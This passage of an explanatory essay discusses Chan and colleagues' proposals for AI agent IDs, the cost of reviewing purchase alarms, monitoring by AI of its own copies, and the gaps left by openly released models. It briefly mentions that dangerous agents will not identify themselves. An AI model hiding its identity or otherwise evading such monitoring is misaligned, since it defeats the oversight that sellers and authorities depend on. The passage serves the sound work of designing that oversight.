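Chan and colleagues would deal with this by showing different parts of an ID to different people. The seller might see only that a recognised company ran the agent, while the police could obtain the user's name. Car number plates work similarly, since anyone can read one but only some people can look up the owner. This is a reasonable answer for the seller, who seldom needs a name as long as someone else can find it. It is less complete for the office that holds the names because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who obtains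 a user's identity can pass it on, deliberately or by accident, and a data breach could make it public.

Whether reviewing alarms is worthwhile depends heavily on the goods. If a person spent fifteen minutes on each of the 407 alarms, finding the ten harmful orders would take about 100 hours. That would be time well spent if the orders were for radioactive material, but far too much if the worst of them were for fake social media followers. With 6,343 false alarms, the same work would take nearly 1,600 hours.

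AI can do some of the reviewing, as Claude did with the 9.2 million transcripts. This lowers the cost, but it means a model is judging the behaviour of other copies of itself, which is one reason to want outside verification. Small sellers could not afford much of this monitoring and would probably do better with a phone number for reporting strange orders.

### Models that nobody watches

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and run them on their own or rented computers. The developer then has no transcripts to search. Chan and colleagues designed much of their scheme for companies that run AI systems for other people, and it is harder to apply when someone runs a system for their own use.

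This is a serious objection to relying on developers, who would miss every purchase made with such a model. It is a less serious objection to monitoring by the other parties, because the agent still needs a way to pay, the seller still has the order and the delivery address, and somebody still has to receive the goods. But monitoring would lose the record of the agent's reasoning, which could have explained an order that looked harmless to everyone else.

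A related objection is that dangerous agents, unlike honest ones, will not identify themselves. A disclosure law does not remove this problem. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, they may still not know which system it is.

Requiring an ID for every order would go too far, because most buyers are people and have no agent to identify. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues accept that a business would find it difficult to require IDs if it also served customers who were not agents. Requiring them would be easier on a channel built only for software, like the two that RentAHuman provides. Chan and colleagues suggest that services that let AI systems make payments could limit the number of payments an agent makes without an ID, but should not block it entirely. They recommend only limited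 experiments for now.

They also see a precedent in HTTPS, the system that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right website. HTTPS became normal because browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted it, without a central authority requiring it. Agent IDs could spread the same way if sellers gave identified agents faster service or higher spending limits.

An agent without an ID would then look to the seller like any other unknown customer. The seller would not check a customer who was buying beehives, but it would have to ask for a licence for goods that already require one, whether or not it suspected that the customer was software.
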